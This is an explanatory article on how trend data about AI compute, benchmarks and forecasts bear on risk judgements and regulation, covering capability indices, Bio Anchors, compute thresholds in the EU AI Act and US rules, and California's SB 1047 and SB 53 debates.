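# How trend data on AI progress bears on judgements of risk and policy

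## From a trend line to a policy judgement

Trend data on artificial intelligence are repeated measurements, over months or years, of what developers put into AI systems or what the systems can do. Researchers collect them to follow the field, and legislators, AI companies and campaigners cite them as grounds for laws, safety rules and warnings. But the data alone do not determine what policy to adopt. Two people can accept the same data and still disagree about what to do because they combine them with different premises.

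Some of the data concern inputs: money, chips and above all training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). CFG, a European think tank, cites growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010, with algorithms also becoming about three times more efficient each year. Other data concern outputs, meaning the abilities of finished models. Researchers measure these with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and with indices that combine many benchmarks. They also use time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. Elicited forecasts measure opinion, since researchers obtain them by asking experts or practised forecasters for a number.

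### Five steps from data to policy

Anyone who argues from such data to a policy takes five steps, whether or not they spell them out:

1. Choose a measure to stand for the thing that matters.
2. Fit a trend to its past values.
3. Extend the trend beyond the last data point (extrapolation).
4. Link the measured ability to a harm or a benefit.
5. Choose an action.

The data are most useful in step 2. Once somebody has picked a measure and a type of curve, statistics can estimate how steep the trend is and whether it has bent. The data also help somewhat with step 1 by showing whether two measures move together, but they cannot show that either one captures what a legislator cares about.

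Step 3 needs a premise about causes. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert 2026) puts the burden of proof on people who expect AI companies' revenue growth to slow sharply. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the essay, replied that a driver who presses the accelerator does not go on to exceed the speed of light, and that a trend predicts nothing without an explanation of its causes. Requiring such an explanation is fair for a forecast of the 2030s but too strict for one of the next few months, when chips already on order and data centres already under construction largely determine what developers can spend.

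Step 4 usually requires a different kind of evidence. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the group's capability index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The same issue described a controlled test of GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. No one could have inferred this from an index score. The test does not show how many criminals would attempt such attacks, or how quickly users would receive the patches.

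Climate economics has the same weakness, despite far longer study. In *Why is the economic impact of climate change so uncertain?*, Somaiya and Holden (2026) found that the spread in estimates of lost GDP comes mainly from uncertainty about how much economic damage a given change in climate would cause, and less from uncertainty about the future climate.

Step 5 brings in tradeoffs and values. People who agree on the danger to browsers could push for faster patching, push for limits on downloadable models, or accept the danger to keep the benefits of those models. The slope of a capability trend affects how urgent the choice is but has little bearing on which option is right.

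### Doubling times, logarithmic charts and intervals

A quantity that grows by the same factor every year has a constant doubling time. If the yearly factor is g, the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log g. For tenfold growth, that is 12 × 0.301, or about 3.6 months. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, which gives a doubling time of about nine months.

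Modest-looking changes in doubling time compound quickly. The evaluation group METR once estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months; a later analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year. Over three years, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 35 and the second by 1,000. An analyst's choice of which years to fit can therefore matter more than any later step in the analysis.

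Charts of such growth generally use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and an upward bend means that the growth rate itself has risen. The choice of axis also affects how dramatic the growth looks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares two popular charts, one of Epoch AI's index rising in a gentle straight line and one of time horizons curving steeply upwards, and argues that they are essentially the same chart with a transformed vertical axis. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, found that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its capability score on the paper's original scale. Under this formula, a straight-line rise in C produces an exponential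 rise in the time horizon, which supports Lewis's argument.

The same paper estimates that the best models improve by 0.55 of these units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The procedure behind such an interval would capture the true slope in 95% of repeated samples, provided the statistical model is right. The formula converts this interval to time horizons that double every 3.4 to 5 months. Ho and colleagues then extend the line to October 2028 and forecast a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The upper end is more than ten times the lower, even though the interval assumes that the trend continues. They call the forecast naive because it makes this assumption without modelling what drives the trend. In *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, Recht (2026) makes the broader complaint that officials and modellers treat error bars as the only way to express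 doubt, when most uncertainty cannot be expressed that way. For example, the interval does not account for a chip embargo or a new training method unless someone included it in the model.

### Saturated tests and the capability index

A benchmark saturates when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. Most do so within years or even months of their release, according to Ho and colleagues. WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, would probably show no difference between OpenAI's o1 and its stronger successor o3, because both would get nearly everything right. A trend line that flattens just below 100% may therefore reflect only the limit of the test. A benchmark can also be too hard to tell models apart. GPT-2 was far better than the first GPT, yet both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Saturation hampers step 3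 as well. As *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out, nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AI of 2035 when no one has yet written questions hard enough for it. METR's November 2026 review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research have also become harder to measure.

A capability index gets round this by borrowing from school examinations. Suppose one pupil sat an easy paper and another a hard one. Their marks are not comparable as they stand, but if enough other pupils sat both papers, the marks of that group reveal how much harder the second one was. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the equation, which comes from a branch of educational statistics known as item response theory:

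expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates stronger from weaker models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one at 150 should score 59% and 72%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model had to take every benchmark, as long as the benchmarks had models in common.

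The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI warns that a score means nothing by itself, and says that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index that improves the estimates of uncertainty around the scores.

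All this treats ability as a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't one, and in their data several Claude models did better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Lewis argues that the index can rank models, but that the distances between them come from assuming an S-shaped curve of the same form for every benchmark. Test-writers also choose questions that current models do badly on, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the speed of AI progress. Time horizons are no better at measuring the size of improvements. If they were proportional to capability, Lewis notes, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined.

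Lewis's objection casts doubt on claims about amounts, such as the claim that progress has doubled in speed, and safety rules can depend on such claims. It does not undermine claims that one model is ahead of another, and a sudden break in the trend is still a reason to look for a cause.

### Conditional forecasts and the averaging rule

A conditional forecast is an estimate, such as a probability, that assumes another event happens. It lets a researcher hold step 3 fixed and study step 4 alone. The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI would outperform the best humans in research, coding and leadership and handle nearly all physical tasks. Schubert reports that they expected economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults in the labour force, compared with 61% now. Since the question specified AI's capabilities, their disagreement with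 people who expect an economic explosion is about something other than the capability trend. Schubert suspects that many respondents never fully absorbed the scenario. That is possible, since forecasters can accept a premise and still picture the world as it is now, which is a general weakness of conditional forecasts.

Conditional forecasts also have to fit together. A person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after learning the answer to some question, each weighted by how likely that answer is:

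P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E) + P(not E) × P(H if not E)

Suppose a forecaster puts 10% on some catastrophe and 40% on a model passing a certain test by 2028. If a pass would raise the first estimate to 19%, a failure has to lower it to 4%, because 0.4 × 19 + 0.6 × 4 = 10. A forecaster who would go to 19% after a pass but stay at 10% after a failure has made a mistake, and should already be at 13.6%. A crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger one, must therefore be able to move that view in both directions.

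The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the rule to reactions like those to the release of GPT-4, when many people tried the new model, found it impressive and became much more worried about AI. This makes sense if the improvement surprised them, but if they expected it, they should already have been more worried. The rule also implies that someone who now gives a risk a probability of 1% should see at most a 2% chance of later finding good reason to raise it to 50%.

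A belief can creep upwards for years without being irrational, as *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* argues in response to people who conclude otherwise. A person at 20% might see a 90% chance of edging up to 22% over the next year and a 10% chance of dropping to 2%. The average is still 20%, so in most years this person will drift upwards without having made any error.

### Bio Anchors and what came after

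For a long time, arguments about when powerful AI would arrive made little use of trend data. AI has no natural measure comparable to temperature in climate forecasting, and so, as Schubert recounts, forecasts often rested on intuition.

Cotra (2020) wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy that soon became known as Bio Anchors. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Karnofsky's plain-language summary of the report, *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. To forecast when TAI might arrive, Cotra first asked how much computing power it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody could afford it.

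Her main argument starts from the human brain, which she estimated performs about 10^15 operations a second, and allows the machine ten times as many. She multiplied that rate by the seconds of thinking in each practice attempt and by the number of attempts, which grows with the size of the model. She was least certain about the length of an attempt, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A year contains about 30 million seconds, so her central estimates range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. Training GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, took about 10^23 FLOP. Other anchors used the computation in a human childhood or in all of animal evolution. The report combined these estimates with projections of chip prices, algorithmic progress and spending. In Karnofsky's summary, it gave transformative AI a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055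 and about 80% by 2100.

The argument combined data on the past growth of compute with two premises: that compute is the bottleneck, and that a brain is a fair guide to how much compute a machine needs. Critics attacked both premises.

Six years later, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributed the report's late dates mainly to its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Later figures, which combine data for 2020 to 2025 with companies' plans, give a rate of 10.7-fold. Spending and chip prices had changed roughly as she projected, but algorithms had improved by about 200% a year, compared with the 30% she assumed. She had based that assumption largely on one study of image recognition, and had written that she spent less time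 on this part than on any other. By simple division, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years to close at 3.6-fold a year and under 12 at 10.7-fold.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was always estimating how much compute human-level AI would require, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. This criticism is harder to check than the one about growth rates. New data corrected the growth rates, which can be checked every year, but the compute requirement remains a guess until somebody builds the system. Even the verdict that a forecast of the 2050s was too late rests on comparison with newer forecasts, since its author did not think that human-level AI had arrived.

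The correction was possible because by then people were collecting the data. Epoch AI now maintains public datasets on AI models, data centres, chip sales and companies, and METR publishes its time horizons. Meanwhile, legislators had begun to write training compute, one of the oldest of these measures, into law.

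## Training compute and the thresholds written into law

By 2023, when governments began drafting rules for the most advanced AI models, researchers had more than a decade of data on training compute. The growth rate that CFG cites, four to five times a year, comes from Epoch AI's database of models. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller share to better hardware. The estimate has changed little since a first analysis in 2022 found about fourfold annual growth. After adding many newer models, Epoch AI recommended four to five times a year as a baseline for forecasts. For frontier language models, the largest of their time, it estimates fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6.

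Outsiders can often estimate a model's training compute. For an ordinary language model, they multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six, because training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The other method is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of that speed they achieved. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

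### What each line triggers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first of these thresholds at 10^26 operations. Companies training a model above it had to tell the federal government about the training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. Both were interim thresholds, to be used until the Commerce Department wrote a better technical definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The general threshold therefore lapsed before any publicly known model had crossed it, although the reporting requirement also covered training runs that companies were still planning.

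A second American rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models needed export controls. The Biden administration issued the rule in its last days, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. Under the current text of *Article 51*, published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Such a model counts as having systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold. The provider must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.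 These duties come on top of those for all general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training data.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model's abilities do not amount to a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The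 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. No developer needs the state's permission to release a model.

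The European and American thresholds differ because their drafters aimed at different models. GPT-4, the leading model when EU negotiators settled the Act in December 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. The European threshold is just below that, and Erben and colleagues think the drafters probably wanted to cover the most capable models of the day. The drafters of the American order set their threshold above every model then known, so they were aiming at the next generation. Both groups could see from the compute data where existing models stood, but the data gave no evidence that risk changes at either threshold.

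### How quickly a fixed line fills up

If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the largest run grows tenfold in 1 / log₁₀(g) years. At 4.5-fold annual growth, it goes from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 18 months. At 4-fold growth this takes 20 months, and at 5-fold growth 17. The growth between two of the best-known models roughly fits these rates. Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 22 times as much as GPT-4, released 23 months earlier in March 2023. That is about fivefold growth a year.

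Once the largest training run passes a compute threshold, other companies' models follow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, tried to forecast how many. They started with two estimates of how fast the world's total AI compute would grow, 6.3-fold and 3.4-fold a year. They gave the second three times the weight of the first, for a combined rate of about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to running models, experiments and other uses.

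The next step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023, the division followed a regular pattern: models in one size class received roughly ten times as much compute in total as models in the class a tenth of their size. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would continue, and that the largest model each year would use somewhere between 5% and 50% of all training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values and counted the models above each line. Their medians, with 90% intervals in brackets, were:

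| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Each year adds more models than the year before, though the percentage growth slows. Kumar and Manning tested their forecasting model on past years and found that the real counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell inside its intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, which seems generous because they had fitted the model to data from those same years. The close match for 2024 (23 predicted, 24 found) is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they had set the size of that year's largest model by hand. The intervals do not account for models missing from the database, which includes only models notable for their cost, popularity,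 performance or influence. This matters less near the frontier, where nearly every model qualifies.

Epoch AI published a projection a month later, based mainly on investment in the largest computing cluster. It expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. For 2030 it projected 235, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. The near-term agreement is only partly reassuring, because both teams relied on the same database. Epoch AI also checked whether its projection was physically plausible, and lowered its assumptions about investment because an early version implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030.

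The experts advising the Commission were far less certain. Their chart of the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP covers dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with intervals whose bounds range from 25 to 2,007. That is too wide to be much help in planning a regulator's staffing. But all of these forecasts show the number rising quickly, and none depends on AI progress speeding up.

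### The counts so far

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 has 33 entries and runs to about mid-2025. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it thinks fell below that level but could not rule out. The true count among the models it examined was therefore between 33 and 55, which fits a forecast of 32 to 64 for the end of that year. The list has Grok-3 above 10^26 and, on a speculative estimate, Claude Opus 4. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, brings the total to three, the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025.

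Many of these estimates are rough because the developers published too little. For some models, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when tested on models with known compute. This method puts Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at 1.6 × 10^25, close enough to the European threshold that either could be below it. The method is also somewhat circular, because it infers compute from ability and the law uses compute as a proxy for ability. A regulator that can demand the real figure from the developer avoids the problem.

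Secrecy now makes the trend harder to measure. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the frontier had kept growing 4.5-fold a year from Grok-3 onwards, the largest run by then would have been around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times bigger than Grok 4. Either the growth of the largest runs slowed or companies stopped releasing the information needed to estimate them. Secrecy probably explains much of the gap, since companies were still adding computing capacity quickly, but the public data are not enough to tell how much. A public count compared with the forecasts for 2026 is therefore likely to be too low.

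The number of models is a practical problem for the AI Office, whose evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is right, that is about two models per staff member. The real workload may be smaller, because some Chinese models are not on sale in Europe and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model may not cover image and video generators. It could also be larger, because Kumar and Manning did not count companies that modify somebody else's model and take on duties of their own.

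### Why use compute at all?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the fullest defence of compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. The study for the Commission, which Heim later co-wrote, makes much the same case. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. Testing the model's abilities can't give a regulator such early notice, because there is no model to test yet. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main training run begins that it will cross the threshold.

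Compute also tracks ability, at least on average. In the same study's chart of 231 language models, those trained with more compute tend to predict text better, as measured by perplexity, which OpenAI's leaders have since proposed as a yardstick for limits on AI. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also excludes universities and small firms without an explicit exemption.

Training compute correlates most weakly with the abilities that a safety regulator most needs to predict. Erben and colleagues report that compute predicts performance averaged over many tasks but is an unreliable guide to performance on any single one. Two models trained with equal compute may differ greatly in their ability to help somebody make a pathogen or break into a power grid. A regulator can use compute to identify models that are probably among the strongest of their year, but needs tests to determine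 whether they are dangerous.

Defenders also say that a large training run is hard to hide because it needs tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A cloud company renting out the chips can also see how heavily the customer uses them. But it is easier to hide what happens inside a big cluster than the cluster itself. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two methods of calculating compute, protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform suspiciously well for their declared size. They concede that thorough verification is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements.

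### What a compute line misses

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is the best-known case against compute thresholds. Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, argues that the relationship between compute and performance is too unstable to support a fixed threshold, that small models now often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and that nobody has shown that risk rises at the chosen levels. She concludes that the thresholds as governments have written them will probably fail to reduce risk.

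A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek provided a good example with its V3 model, which, as CFG notes, performed about as well as GPT-4o with a fraction of the training compute. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. The original GPT-4 is at twice the threshold, so a rule based on compute alone would supervise it more closely than V3, even though it is older and less capable.

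Distillation can also keep a model below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets much of the large model's ability with a small part of the compute. European regulators have partly closed this gap. Technology's Legal Edge explains that a developer must include the compute that went into the original model when deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose. This is simple when one company makes both models, but a company that distils a competitor's model through its public interface may not know how much compute the competitor used.

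Compute spent when a model is used is harder to account for. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely used model to answer better by reasoning at length before replying, and a user who pays for more reasoning can get better answers from the same model. The AI Act counts only computation meant to improve a model before deployment, so it leaves out this extra compute. Including it would be difficult because the amount varies with every question.

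Erben and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the link between the first, largest phase of training and a model's abilities has weakened, and that they would have given different advice a year earlier. They also say that compute thresholds would fail altogether if developers stopped training bigger base models and instead improved existing ones by cheaper methods, but they saw no sign of this in 2025. Both statements can be true, because developers were still spending more on training each year even as that spending explained less of what their models could do.

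### A first filter, with other criteria

Heim and Koessler respond to such objections by giving compute a smaller role. As Kumar and Manning summarise it, compute should be an initial filter that picks out models for further scrutiny, not the basis for deciding which safety measures a developer has to take. This makes false alarms tolerable, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold faces some testing and paperwork. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, so a law needs another way to cover them.

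The AI Act lets the Commission designate models as posing systemic risk. The criteria include a model's performance on benchmarks and its number of users, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Commission to a model it has overlooked. A Joint Research Centre study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. Some risks, such as the effects of a biased model, depend more on how widely it is used than on how capable it is. But a compute threshold applies automatically, whereas designation requires officials to notice a model and build a case, which the Commission is unlikely to do often with 36 staff.

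California's revenue test indicates whether a developer can afford the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor guide to what the developer's model can do. A small company with a very capable model is therefore exempt from those duties.

Hooker would also replace the fixed threshold with one that changes as models do, and with an index that combines several measures of risk. Neither side thinks that compute alone should settle how a government treats a model. They disagree about whether a flawed threshold is better than none while regulators work on the alternatives. The answer depends on how often the threshold would miss a dangerous model, which forecasts of model counts don't measure.

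### Raising or lowering the line

Almost everyone agrees that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date, but trend data alone cannot settle whether to raise or lower it. Suppose a regulator set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations in 2023 and revised it three years later. To cover only the most advanced models, the regulator would raise it in step with the largest training runs, which grow by a factor of 4.5 each year. That means multiplying it by 4.5³, or about 91, to get 9 × 10^26. To cover models that can do what worried people in 2023, the regulator would lower it to account for algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. That means dividing it by 27, to get 4 × 10^23. The first threshold is about 2,500 times the second.

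Erben and colleagues prefer the first question, partly for practical reasons. A threshold lowered over time to track a fixed level of ability would cover a very large number of models, many of them old. According to Epoch AI, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 by May 2025. Erben and colleagues also point out that a given ability may become less dangerous as society adapts to it. They recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This is sensible for early warning of new abilities, but much less so if the main worry is that a known dangerous ability becomes cheap, because the raised threshold would stop covering models with that ability just as more people could afford to train them.

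A single increase in the threshold would soon be outdated. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, 47 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2027, about as many as exceeded 10^25 two years earlier. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number of models. Kumar and Manning expect it to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. But developers could not be sure in advance whether a planned model would be covered, and the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which companies increasingly do not disclose.

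The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act. The AI Act Service Desk's text says that the Commission "shall" amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does this by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on its plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Epoch AI's list puts two models from the French company Mistral at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25, which helps explain their interest. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has warned prominently about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported a revision and a way for developers to contest the result.

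Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that nine months later the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then amended other parts of the Act, but the threshold in force at the end of that month was still 10^25. Governments and experts with quite different aims had concluded from the growth figures that the threshold was out of date, but the Commission began enforcing it unchanged.

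Under SB 53, California's legislature decides whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The state's Department of Technology must make a recommendation on this each year, the first by 1 January 2027.

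## California's AI bills and the demand for evidence first

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on the most advanced AI models, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. A year later he signed the second attempt, SB 53, which covers models of the same size. In between, legislators and researchers argued over how much evidence a government needs before it regulates a harm that has not yet happened. SB 1047's supporters relied on a forecast of rapid progress, but the best-known letters for and against the bill contained no measured growth rate.

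### The evidence cited in 2024

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, as TIME reported. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train, a size that no model had yet reached. Developers would have had to test such models for the ability to cause severe harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. They would also have faced a narrow form of liability. Russell, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, listed four conditions that all had to hold before a developer owed damages:

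- The model caused or materially enabled a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage.
- The model was above both size limits.
- A search engine, a weaker model or public information could not have enabled the same harm.
- The developer had failed to take reasonable care.

On 7 August 2024, California's politicians received one letter supporting the bill and another opposing it. In the supporting letter, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the bare minimum. They predicted that rejecting it would look more clearly mistaken "within a year", when the next generation of models came out, and thought that some catastrophic risks could emerge within years rather than decades. They offered these forecasts as the judgement of people who understood the systems, and included no benchmark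 or chart. A month later, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), employees of leading AI companies also said they believed that the strongest models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons and attack infrastructure. The case for the bill therefore depended on extrapolating AI progress and on linking models' abilities to harm, and its supporters based both on expert opinion.

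Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote the opposing letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties or produced weapons, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also cited a federal review that had advised the government to monitor openly released models but not to restrict them yet. Her best argument was that the bill relied on safety tests and standards that did not exist, which would remain a problem even if AI improved quickly. Russell and colleagues replied that the leading companies had already promised to test for severe risks, and that a duty of reasonable care could adapt as the tests improved.

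Research on capability trends appears once in this exchange, in a footnote. Writing twelve days later, Lofgren and a fellow member of Congress, Eshoo (2024), cited a paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo on "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of a sum right to earn a point. If its accuracy per digit rises steadily from 80% to 90% to 99%, its score leaps from 11% to 35% to 90%. Lofgren and Eshoo fairly used the paper to show that experts disagreed about basic concepts. But the paper gives no reason to think that AI is improving slowly, and smooth improvement would make dangerous abilities easier to forecast.

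Other opponents made objections that no capability data could settle. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) criticized the bill for regulating the development of models instead of their misuse. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected to the precautionary principle, under which the maker of a new product must show that it is safe. The R Street letter treated the bill as requiring a guarantee against misuse, although the version that reached Newsom required only reasonable care.

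### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe and that safety protocols "must be adopted". He did not ask for observed harm first, but he did want trend data, and he found the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

He offered none in his own message, apart from a remark that capabilities were growing at an impressive pace, which was if anything a reason to act sooner. His more specific objections concerned the design of the bill. Like Hooker, he doubted that size was a good guide to danger, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Trend data could have helped here by showing how quickly small models catch up with large ones. He also complained that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in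 a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. A trajectory analysis would not resolve that objection, because it is about what the law should regulate.

In a press release from California Senate District 11, Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence, and said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill.

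Newsom asked a group of experts for the missing analysis. They were to study the trajectory of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The best known was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Fortune (2024) reported that Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and that her AI company, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Critics had reason to expect a report that suited the industry, but the group sent its draft to reviewers from both camps. They included Bengio and Lessig, who had backed the bill, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of forecasts of AI catastrophe.

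### The working group's report

The group published a draft in March 2025 and, after public feedback, a final version in June (California Governor's Office, 2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. But it rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence, and also included simulations, adversarial tests, historical comparisons and reasoned prediction. It gave the example that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. The example is a little too easy, because physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions, whereas the report itself describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature.

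To answer Newsom's question about the trajectory, they drew on the first International AI Safety Report, an expert review commissioned by governments. Training compute had clearly grown, but experts still disagreed about whether capabilities would now advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and there was partial evidence for all three views.

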